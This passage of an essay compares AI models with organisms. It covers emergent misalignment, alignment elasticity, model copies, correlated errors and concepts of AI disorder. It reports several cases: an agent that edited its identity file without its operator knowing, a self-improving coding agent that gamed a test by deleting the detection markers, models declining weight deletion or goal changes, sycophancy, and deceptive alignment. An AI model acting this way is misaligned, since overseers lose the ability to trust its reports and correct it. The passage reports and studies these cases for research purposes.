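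Training on other narrow datasets has similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. One version of this raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent, well above its original level, but 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned.

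The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, they calculated

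Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50 to 75 per cent, for instance, gives Δ = 0.5 because it covers half the remaining distance to 100 per cent. The average Δ over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the damage rather than fine-tuning itself.

Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the adapters reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may simply have had less effect on it. The study included only one training run for each combination of model and dataset. It found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas Betley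 and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models.

A single overall rate can also hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the usual questions but increased discrimination by 0.18, a side effect that a developer relying on those questions would have missed.

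Better timing does not seem to stop narrow training from causing broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested a model every ten training steps and found no good point to stop, because its coding on the trained task kept improving while its misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, but none produced a strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad damage.

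### Genes with many effects

Biologists call this problem pleiotropy, meaning that one gene affects several traits. People born without a working copy of the gene CCR5 resist most strains of HIV, but are more likely to become severely ill if they catch West Nile virus. Disabling CCR5 with perfect accuracy would still cause both effects.

Gene editing can also change DNA at the wrong place. Weight editing largely avoids this, because a computer changes only the numbers specified. But even an accurate edit can have side effects because of pleiotropy, where one part of a system serves several functions. Changing a gene or a weight matrix to alter one function can disturb the others.

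Betley and colleagues describe evidence of shared parts in language models. Another team used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that training on insecure code strengthens. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, then became active in response to questions unrelated to code. Zhang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning changed internal activity on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap.

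The biological warning therefore holds here, despite the difference in access. It depends on a shared part having several functions, which is true of both systems, and researchers have measured the resulting side effects in AI. The analogy doesn't predict how large those effects will be. The range from 0.565 to 0.001 is a reason to test each model rather than assume that all fine-tuning is as harsh as chemotherapy.

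### Return to earlier behaviour

A change that affects more than intended may also fail to last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, which they call elasticity. They first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the most examples in the first round started with the best scores, but their scores dropped faster in the second round. The drop then slowed as the models neared their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

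Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, so the stiffer one stretches less:

k₁ · Δl₁ = k₂ · Δl₂

In this theory, the amount of data corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in how well the model fits that data corresponds to the stretch. If a model learned from a million examples of one kind and a thousand of another, a small amount of new training would disturb its fit to the smaller set about 1,000 times as much. The result relies on simplifying assumptions about the data, but it offers a reason why safety training, which uses far less text than pretraining, might be easy to undo.

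Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the pull works in both directions. Models that they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for this pull, the rebound force. In its simplest form it is

R = −a·c₊ + (1 − a)·c₋

where a is the probability that the model's answer will be a good one. The number c₊ measures how narrow the good answers are: it is the probability that two independent draws from the next tokens that lead to good answers will be the same. The number c₋ does the same for bad answers. With c₊ = c₋ = 0.5, a model that answers well 90 per cent of the time has R = −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, a pull towards bad answers. One that answers well 10 per cent of the time has R = +0.40. If the good answers are narrower, with c₊ = 0.8, the pull on the first model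 grows to −0.67. Safety training on varied answers should therefore last better, and in their experiments it did.

Returning a model to its earlier behaviour does not erase what it learned. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until their scores were close to the starting point, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A model whose misalignment seems to have gone may therefore be easier to misalign again.

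Some of the evidence for quick reversals is weaker than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove its misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. They noticed, however, that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. In the safety experiments by Huang and colleagues, the safe and unsafe answers came from different sources, so differences in style may have affected those results too.

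A model's weights change only when someone trains or edits them. Its return to earlier behavior therefore differs from a patient's relapse, which can happen without any new cause, and from the movement of Waddington's ball, which rolls back into its valley by itself. A developer who continues fine-tuning for unrelated purposes should test for this return after every round, but has no reason to expect it once the weights stop changing.

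Researchers also disagree about how elasticity relates to emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the misalignment to the erosion of a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a pretrained model without that training.

### An agent that rewrote its identity file

Files change more easily than weights. Jeong's main example is an OpenClaw agent called Hazel_OC, whose SOUL.md changed 14 times in 30 days. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made 12. The agent deleted the phrase "eager to please" from its description, rewrote its rules on compliance, and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. The operator did not know about most of these edits until the agent compared the versions and reported them.

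M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), a later case report on the same agent, reports 23 edits over four weeks. By the agent's own classification, 11 followed posts that had won upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and five were responses to security problems. The agent's operator requested four, and three had no outside prompt. The file originally opened with the instruction "Be helpful and accurate." In the second week, after an opinionated post did well, the agent replaced this with an instruction to have opinions and feel free to disagree.

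The two reports give different totals, but both say the agent made more than 80 per cent of the edits without a request. They differ more in what they imply about autonomy. Jeong's account suggests the agent was steadily asserting itself, while M-CARE describes it as mostly adapting to its audience. The version history is good evidence of what changed and when, but the reasons for the changes are the agent's own interpretation.

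This case involves one agent on one platform, with no comparison group. Jeong says the agent's weights never changed, but M-CARE lists the underlying model as unspecified. Unless someone recorded the exact model, a silent update by its provider could have contributed to the change in behaviour. The case shows that an agent's persona can drift without its operator noticing, but not how often this happens.

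Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) tracked three agents for 22 days and recorded 707 file edits in 335 sessions, or about 11 per agent per day. Many of these edits were to essays, daily logs and task lists. Only 71 changed the main memory file, roughly one per agent per day. Counting every edit as a change of identity would therefore exaggerate the rate about tenfold, and even an edit to the memory file may record only an appointment.

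In other systems, researchers check each change before building on it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own code while the underlying model's weights stayed fixed. They tested each new version on programming problems and kept the working ones in an archive, from which later versions could start. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. This approach depends on reliable tests. In a separate test meant to reduce false claims about using tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

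Agents may also object to changes. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained five models to regard themselves as their weights, tools, access and memory combined, then asked them to approve or decline modifications. The models declined to have their weights deleted in 19 to 70 per cent of answers, depending on the model. One model declined 36 per cent of proposed changes to its memory and 64 per cent of changes to its goals. The models were only answering questions, so these results don't show what they would do if they controlled the files.

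### Inferences that depend on slow change

Some conclusions about organisms depend on change being slow compared with another process. Natural selection, for example, tests mutations as they arise, so the working genes in a living animal have survived many rounds of testing. A persona file that an agent has edited 12 times in a month may have passed no test. The fact that its current contents have lasted is evidence that they work well only if something removed the versions that did not. In Hazel_OC's case upvotes may have done this, but they selected for popularity rather than safety.

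Species can also adapt to each other. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, the virus killed nearly all the animals it infected. Within years, less deadly strains had become common and rabbits had begun to evolve resistance. This was fast for evolution, but the virus and the rabbits both had time for many generations. People adapt to an AI system by learning which of its answers to double-check. If the system changes every week and they need a month to learn its weaknesses, they will always be guarding against the faults of an earlier version. Anyone who argues that society will adjust to AI as species adjust to one another needs evidence about how fast AI systems change and how fast people adapt to them.

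Tracing descent requires that relatives keep some of what they inherited. *LLM DNA* shows with its family trees that tracing often works for weights. It works less well for persona files, because two agents that start with the same template can rewrite it completely within weeks, while unrelated agents can copy each other's text. An investigator may need separate histories of an agent's weights and files to trace where its behaviour came from.

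A diagnosis holds only as long as its cause persists. A doctor who finds an inherited disorder in a baby can expect the mutation to persist for decades, so one genetic test can guide a lifetime of care. If an AI model's fault lies in its weights, the diagnosis holds for as long as the developer uses those weights. A fault caused by a sentence in SOUL.md may disappear with the next edit, and one caused by a particular conversation may be gone by the next session. A report on an agent should therefore specify the part and version it covers.

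These inferences fail when the system changes faster than the process that is supposed to filter it, adapt to it or describe it. AI's speed alone does not make them fail. Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, and biologists still use selection and descent to study them.

### A 30-day evaluation of a system that changes every 10 days

Suppose a safety evaluation takes 30 days and the system changes on days 10, 20 and 30. The evaluators run a third of their tests in each ten-day period, always on the current version. When they deliver their verdict on day 30, the system has just changed again, so they have run no tests on the version now in use.

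How much of the verdict still applies depends on how much each change matters. Suppose each one alters the correct result of a random 10 per cent of the tests, and that altered results do not change back. Results from the first ten days have been through three changes, those from the next ten days two, and the latest ones one. The share that is still correct is

(0.9³ + 0.9² + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 81 per cent

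After three more changes, on day 60, the share of correct results falls to about 59 per cent. If each change instead alters half of the results, only 29 per cent are correct on day 30. The evaluators would also not know which results had become wrong, and even one wrong result might concern the most dangerous behaviour.

They could instead test a frozen copy of the first version for the whole 30 days. The results would then be three changes old, and if each change made 10 per cent of the still-correct results wrong, only 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent would still be correct. But they would all describe a single version, whereas the 81 per cent comes from a mixture of three. A developer could also run three evaluations at a time and hold back each version until its own 30-day evaluation was complete, so that fully tested versions could still come out every ten days. Holding versions back doesn't work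 for an agent that edits its own files while people are using it.

What has to stay constant depends on the verdict. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes describing an agent by nine components, which include its weights, prompts, memory, tools, goals and the permissions that outside software enforces. Listing the components separately makes it possible to say which changes affect which conclusions:

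| Verdict | What must stay constant |
|---|---|
| Without outside help, the model does not know how to make a certain poison | The weights |
| The agent refuses to reveal customers' data | The weights, prompts, memory, goals and tools |
| The agent can't make payments | The permissions and the software that enforces them |

The last verdict could still hold after any number of edits to SOUL.md, as long as the agent can't change its permissions or find another way to pay, but the second might no longer hold after one edit. Regulators face the same problem with medical software that keeps changing after approval.

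Evaluators could make the second verdict last longer by testing the same weights with many persona files, including hostile ones. The agent could then edit its persona without a new evaluation, as long as the new file stayed within the range they had tested. That range is hard to define because two files that differ by only a few words may produce very different behaviour. Evaluators would need evidence that results from the files they tested also hold for the ones in between.

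## Copying, rewinding and full access

A model's weights are a file that can be copied exactly, so evaluators can test the same weights with many persona files. For the same reason, a developer can pause a model, reload an earlier checkpoint, run thousands of instances at once and read every number in the network. These are differences of kind from living things, unlike AI's speed, which is a difference of degree. Nobody can duplicate an adult animal, return it to last week's state or read out everything it has learned.

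### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) distinguishes mortal from immortal computation. In mortal computation, a learning system can save a great deal of energy by exploiting the quirks of its own analogue hardware, but its knowledge works only on that hardware and dies with it. Brains compute this way, so a complete list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless to another person, whose neurons behave and connect differently. Digital computation is immortal because any suitable machine can run the same weights, though it needs more power and more precisely manufactured hardware.

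Hinton reached this view in early 2023 while trying to design analogue computers that could run language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. He had spent the previous 50 years assuming that networks would improve by becoming more like brains, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

A mortal system can teach another only by producing outputs for it to imitate. In a 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that people pass on information at about 10 bits a second. Copies of a digital model can exchange trillions of bits a second, while people would need about 3,200 years to pass on one trillion bits at that rate.

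The copies do this by pooling their weight updates. Each of N copies reads different text and computes the slope of its own loss, Lᵢ, for every weight. They then average the slopes:

(1/N) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂w = ∂/∂w [(1/N) Σ Lᵢ]

The right-hand side is the slope that a single copy would have computed from all the text. Every copy applies the same averaged update, so the copies stay identical.

Counting the bits in a weight update exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other. One update to the larger Olmo 3 model's 32 billion weights takes 512 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The 8 million tokens used to compute it take only 256 million bits, at about 4 bytes each, and any copy could compute the whole update from that text. Pooling mainly saves work, because 1,000 copies can read 8,000 tokens each and all benefit from the full 8 million, whereas each of 1,000 students has to study the whole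 course.

Pooling also works best when the copies share their updates often. Gilestro's lineages trained separately for a whole generation before each forced merge, and they eventually lost most of their skills. Pooling doesn't happen automatically among deployed agents, because their weights normally stay fixed. A thousand customer-service agents learn nothing from one another unless someone gives them a shared memory or trains a new model on their records.

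### One individual or a thousand

If those thousand agents share one set of weights, it is unclear how many individuals there are. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main candidates for the individual that would have a mind, if any did.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function defined by the architecture and weights | It behaves very differently in different contexts |
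| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The provider may switch models partway through |
| Thread | A chain of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another | One individual may be spread across several models |

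Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, along with two candidates of their own based on personas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also carry internal information forward. In Llama 3 70B, 8 heads in each of 80 layers can draw on each of 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

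This answer is weaker than it looks, because a computer can delete those stored numbers and recalculate them from the transcript and the weights, which together determine them. It still gives a reason to treat a switch of models as a real break, since a different model would calculate different numbers from the same transcript.

Pando, a clonal stand of aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 stems that grew from one seed and share a root system. Botanists call the whole plant a genet and each stem a ramet. By analogy, the thousand agents are one genet and a thousand ramets. Someone tracing a flaw in the weights should count one, while someone tracing a leak of private data from memory files should count a thousand. Identical twins can also be counted either way, since a geneticist may treat them as one genotype but a court treats them as two people.

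The comparison with Pando fails if it implies that the agents are in contact. Aspen stems can pass water to each other through their roots, but agents exchange nothing unless someone connects them. The distinction also doesn't show which of the candidates, if any, could have interests of its own.

### Generations after a rewind

Reloading a checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. Seed banks are a partial counterpart. In 2005, researchers in Israel germinated a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old. The seed preserved the palm's DNA but not an adult tree, whereas a checkpoint saved late in training preserves nearly everything the model had learned.

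Frozen bacteria are a closer match for AI checkpoints. The biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* in 1988, and his team froze samples every 500 generations. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The team thawed earlier samples and let them evolve again. Only samples from after about generation 20,000 evolved the ability again, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it more likely. AI developers can similarly restart training from successive checkpoints to find out when a fault became likely.

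Restarting from a saved model makes it unclear what a generation is. Suppose a developer trains model A into B and B into C, then two years later trains a saved copy of A into D. D is the newest model, but by descent it is B's sibling, one generation before C. Plants grown from stored seed raise the same problem, and counting links between parent and child solves it in both cases. Gilestro's drift formula requires this count, not the number of years. If each model learned from its parent's output, C has been through two rounds of random loss and D only one.

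To repeat a training run exactly, a developer needs the order of the data and any running averages kept by the optimiser, as well as the saved weights. Even a tiny difference early in training can lead to a different network. Rewinding a model also does not undo its effects on the outside world. Emails sent by an agent remain sent, and people who have downloaded the weights keep their copies.

### Death when the file survives

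Jeong quotes a subagent that expected to "end" when it finished its task, leaving its thoughts only in log files. This is weak evidence that the subagent had any experiences, but it raises the question of what would be lost. If the log contains every token, a developer can load the same weights, feed in the log and let the subagent continue where it stopped. The computer would recalculate the subagent's internal activity from the text.

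Human death combines several events that can happen separately in AI. A process can stop while its log and weights survive, which is closer to a seed's dormancy than to death. Deleting a long-running agent's memory files destroys what made that agent distinctive, while other agents continue to use the weights. Deleting the last copy of the weights resembles the extinction of a clone.

Saying that an AI system has died is misleading unless the writer specifies what is gone. As *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* points out, a model can survive the end of one deployment if it identifies with its weights, but not if it identifies with a single instance. The distinction also matters for removing a dangerous model, because shutting down one server achieves little if copies exist elsewhere.

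### A population without variation

A thousand identical copies of a model have no genetic diversity, so Gilestro's measure H is zero. The covariance in Price's equation is also zero, because the weights don't vary. Selection among the copies therefore can't change the weights, even if people run some copies far more than others. Selection can still act on the copies' memory and persona files if these differ.

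Aphids can reproduce without mating, which produces clusters of nearly identical insects. An ecologist calculating how much sap a cluster drinks would still call it a population. A thousand copies of an AI agent are a population in the same sense, since they can send a thousand emails. Calling them a population becomes misleading when someone treats their judgements as a thousand independent opinions.

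Begin, Gho and colleagues measured this failure in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). In their simulated market, ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct, and the price reflected their combined opinion. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always erred together.

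If N forecasts have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent forecasts, gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.696 are equivalent to only 1.38 independent agents (N_eff). At that correlation, adding more agents can never raise N_eff above 1/ρ, or about 1.44. Measurements with 5 to 40 agents gave values between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was no more accurate than one agent. Llama agents that answered alone still had a correlation of 0.59, so watching the same prices was not the only cause of the correlation.

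Identical copies can produce different outputs because the program normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 97 per cent at T = 0.3. Two copies then choose the same token 61 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 93 per cent of the time at T = 0.3.

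Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little effect on accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, partly because the copies were wrong more often, with accuracy dropping from about 70 to 62 per cent.

### Cloned crops and correlated errors

AI companies that build different products on one base model may give them all the same weakness, as happened with maize. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the maize crop in the United States. Farmers had planted many different hybrids, but most of these had inherited the same component, Texas cytoplasm, which made them vulnerable. Seed companies liked it because it saved labour. Each organisation may also have good reason to choose the most accurate AI system available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theory by Jon Kleinberg and Manish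 Raghavan in which such choices can leave society worse off than more varied, less accurate judgements would.

Evidence suggests that separately developed models, and not only copies of one model, tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

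One pair of models, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A geneticist would suspect common descent from such a match.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions and their answer key rather than from similarities between the models. A question can have one especially tempting wrong answer, and the question set that both leaderboards used is known to contain some mistakes in its answer key. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will often give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. But Kim and colleagues also found the link between accuracy and agreement when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings. *Great Models Think Alike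 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as ability rose, and it warns that AI systems may then fail to catch one another's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the employers' preferences were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case careful human recruiters would also have rejected them.

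*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters give each of 100 events a 70 per cent chance and 70 of them happen, both have errors of −0.3 on those 70 and +0.7 on the other 30. Their errors are perfectly correlated even though their probabilities were right. So part of the reported correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such finding depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions the researchers compare.

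The comparison with crops therefore holds for the danger of copies, but it makes the remedy look too easy. Farmers can plant a variety that resists the fungus, while AI models from different companies may still share training text and methods. In tests by Begin and colleagues, agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, helped almost as much, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

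An attacker who finds a harmful prompt can send it to every copy of a model at once, whereas a crop fungus has to travel from field to field. But a developer can correct one set of weights and replace all the copies under its control, while a farmer has to replant.

### One copy treated, the other left alone

Although shared weights weaken a crowd of forecasters, they are useful in an experiment. A doctor can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, so medical researchers compare groups. Identical twins come closest to a matched pair. While the astronaut Scott Kelly spent 340 days on the International Space Station, his twin brother Mark stayed on Earth. Researchers compared them, but the brothers had already lived different lives for half a century.

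Two copies of a model start out identical, which helps isolate the effect of training only one of them further. Begin and colleagues used such a pair to study why agents make errors together. Both models came from one checkpoint of Llama 3 8B that had learned from worked examples. One also received preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that raters preferred. The correlation between agents running on the same model was 0.18 without this training and 0.64 with it.

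Preference training therefore changed the correlation, but the size of the change is hard to interpret. The model without this training was right only 54 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and agents that are nearly guessing seldom err together. A comparison using the Tulu 3 models avoids most of this problem, because the version without preference training was right 64 per cent of the time. In that comparison, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a larger pair, with 70 billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy rose from 68 to 78 per cent, so the same training can make each agent more accurate while making a group of them less diverse.

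Researchers can extend the method in ways that no clinic could. They can give one copy treatment A, another treatment B, a third both and a fourth neither, to measure whether the treatments interact. They can also give two copies the same treatment, with the data in a different order for each. If those two differ as much as a treated and an untreated copy do, the treatment may have had no effect.

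Even when the copies match exactly, the result applies only to the starting model they came from. We learn no more about Qwen from testing a thousand copies of Llama than from testing one, and the narrow training described earlier damaged some models badly and others hardly at all.

### Reading every number

Researchers can inspect these copies more completely than any brain. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but it did not give the strength of each connection. A model's file contains every weight, and a computer can record every activation as the model answers.

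Full access to a network doesn't by itself explain its answers. In the interview transcribed by Digital Watch, Hinton imagines a network answering a yes-or-no question from 600,000 weak patterns favouring "yes" and 300,000 equally weak ones favouring "no". The answer is clearly "yes", but no short list of patterns explains it.

A neuron's effect also depends on the activations of other neurons. Suppose a later step multiplies neuron A's activation by neuron B's, as some steps in language models do. Raising A by 1 increases the result by 2 when B is 2 and reduces it by 2 when B is −2, so A has no fixed effect. Hinton once set up a computer so that the mouse buttons raised or lowered single weights in a small network, and found it very hard to improve the network by hand.

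Also, only those who hold the weights have full access. Many companies let outsiders send prompts to a model but not download it. Those outsiders can't read its activations, save a checkpoint or train a matched pair of copies unless the company lets them. They may not know whether the model they test today is the one they tested last month. If the company withdraws the model, they can't repeat their experiments, even though the weights may still exist.

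## Health, disease and diagnosis

Someone who can read every weight and activation in a model may still not know whether anything is wrong with it. To judge that, they need a standard for how the model ought to be. Doctors seldom have to ask where their standards come from, because almost everyone agrees that a heart should pump blood. Philosophers of medicine have argued about where doctors' standards come from since the 1970s, and their two best-known theories both rely on facts about organisms that are not true of models.

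### Disease as a failure of function

Christopher Boorse holds that each part of an organism has a natural function, its normal contribution to survival and reproduction. A part is diseased if it performs this function much less well than is typical for members of the species of the same sex and similar age. An adult's heart pumps about five litres of blood a minute at rest, so one that pumps only two is diseased, regardless of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* calls this approach naturalism because it makes what counts as a malfunction a scientific question.

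Jerome Wakefield adds a value judgement. *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* quotes his formula that "a disorder is a harmful dysfunction". The standards of the person's culture determine what is harmful. Dysfunction is a matter of fact and means that some internal mechanism cannot do what natural selection shaped it to do. As *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* explains, the heart's function on this view is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

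Boorse counts a cherry angioma, a small red growth of blood vessels in the skin, as pathological, but Wakefield does not call it a disorder, because it does no harm. An adult who can't read because nobody taught them may be badly off, but has no disorder under either theory because no mechanism has failed.

### Whose standard applies to a model

Natural selection did not shape language models, so nothing in them has a function in Wakefield's sense. Training is a poor substitute for selection in defining function, because it can reinforce faults too. Gradient descent strengthened the induction circuit because continuing repeated text lowered the loss, so continuing repeated text could be called the circuit's function. But if human raters preferred flattery and training reinforced it, flattering people would be a function of the trained network by the same reasoning, and a model that flattered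 people would count as healthy.

Some philosophers define function without reference to evolution, as whatever a part does to keep its organism going. Organisms sweat when they are hot and close their own wounds, so some states are bad for them regardless of what anyone wants. A model does nothing to preserve its weights, and a weights file that produces only gibberish lasts as long on a disk as one that answers every question correctly. An agent that had to earn money to rent its own processors would be more like an organism, since its failures could shut it down.

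That leaves the standards of makers, users and the public, who can disagree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to *M-CARE*, it praised ordinary remarks and abandoned correct positions under slight pressure. OpenAI later explained that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, while some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. The update satisfied users who wanted encouragement but failed those who needed to know whether a business plan was sound. OpenAI's published specification ruled out sycophancy, and the public has an interest in not having false beliefs confirmed on a large scale. Whether the model's answers were healthy therefore depends on the standard used, and no measurement of the network can determine which standard should count.

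*Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* quotes the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford's observation that people largely agree about what makes a heart good or bad, so the values involved go unnoticed. They disagree much more about emotion, desire and belief, which psychiatrists have to assess. Similarly, people agree that a model that produces gibberish is broken, but they disagree about how often a model should refuse a request or argue with its user.

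### Whether a fault is a disease

One reply is that a designed function is enough to identify a malfunction, since we can recognise failed brakes without a theory of evolution. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) takes this approach, defining a pathology in an AI system as a persistent and maladaptive departure from "normative or intended operation" that significantly impairs the system.

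This works well when the intention is clear, but it can blur the difference between a malfunction and a bad design. Brakes that were always too weak for the car still match their design, unlike brakes that have worn out. If training rewarded flattery, sycophancy is a design fault that every copy of the model has, so engineers need to change the training rather than restore one damaged copy. *M-CARE* calls the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update a "recall", which is what manufacturers do with faulty cars.

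The word "disease" is worth using for an AI system only if it means more than "fault". In modern medicine, it usually implies that a single process causes a group of symptoms and recurs in different patients. A doctor who recognises the process can predict what will happen next. The word could be useful for AI in the same way, but only where someone has shown that such a process exists.

"Disease" also suggests that someone is suffering from it. In Wakefield's theory, the harm falls on the person who has the disorder, whereas Jeong counts harm to users, systems and other agents. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* warns that if psychiatry based its concept of disorder only on values, it could classify behaviour as illness because people disapprove of it. A company might similarly diagnose a disorder in a model that was right to refuse an order.

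Developers can often do without the word "disease". The philosopher Germund Hesslow argues that most clinical decisions depend on how to improve a patient's condition, not on whether it is a disease. A developer can likewise measure sycophancy, decide how much is acceptable and try to reduce it without classifying it as a disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one naturalist view by comparing diseases to weeds. Gardeners' preferences determine which plants are weeds, but a botanist can still discover how each one grows. AI disorders may be similar, in that people decide which behaviors count as disorders and researchers discover what causes each one.

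### Catalogues of AI disorders

Watson and Hessami list 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, from failures of knowledge to the rejection of human values. In "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome", a system becomes useless because its moral caution is too rigid. In "Parasitic Hyperempathy", which covers much of what others call sycophancy, a system puts a user's feelings before accuracy. Watson and Hessami stress that the psychiatric terms are analogies and don't imply that machines are conscious or suffer.

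Jeong divides findings into those people observe from outside, such as a false statement, and those they detect inside the network, such as units that never activate. Jeong likens this to the medical distinction between signs, which a doctor observes, and symptoms, which a patient reports. The comparison doesn't fit, because a measurement inside the network is also a sign, like a blood test result. The closest thing to a symptom is what a model writes about itself.

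Jeong also gives diagnostic criteria for five syndromes:

- **Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome:** instructions and trained tendencies pull in opposite directions.
- **Cogitative Cascade Disorder:** behaviour changes abruptly once resources fall below some level.
- **Deceptive Alignment Syndrome:** the model behaves well during evaluation but pursues other goals in use.
- **Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder:** flattery progresses by degrees to active deception.
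- **Canalization Rigidity Disorder:** the model can't adapt to what a situation requires.

The Model Temperament Index, by contrast, is meant to describe models without judging them. It scores each model from 0 to 100 on four axes and converts each score into a letter.

| Axis | What it measures | Poles |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much answers change when the input varies | Fluid or Anchored |
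| Compliance | How closely behaviour follows instructions | Guided or Independent |
| Sociality | How much effort goes into interaction | Connected or Solitary |
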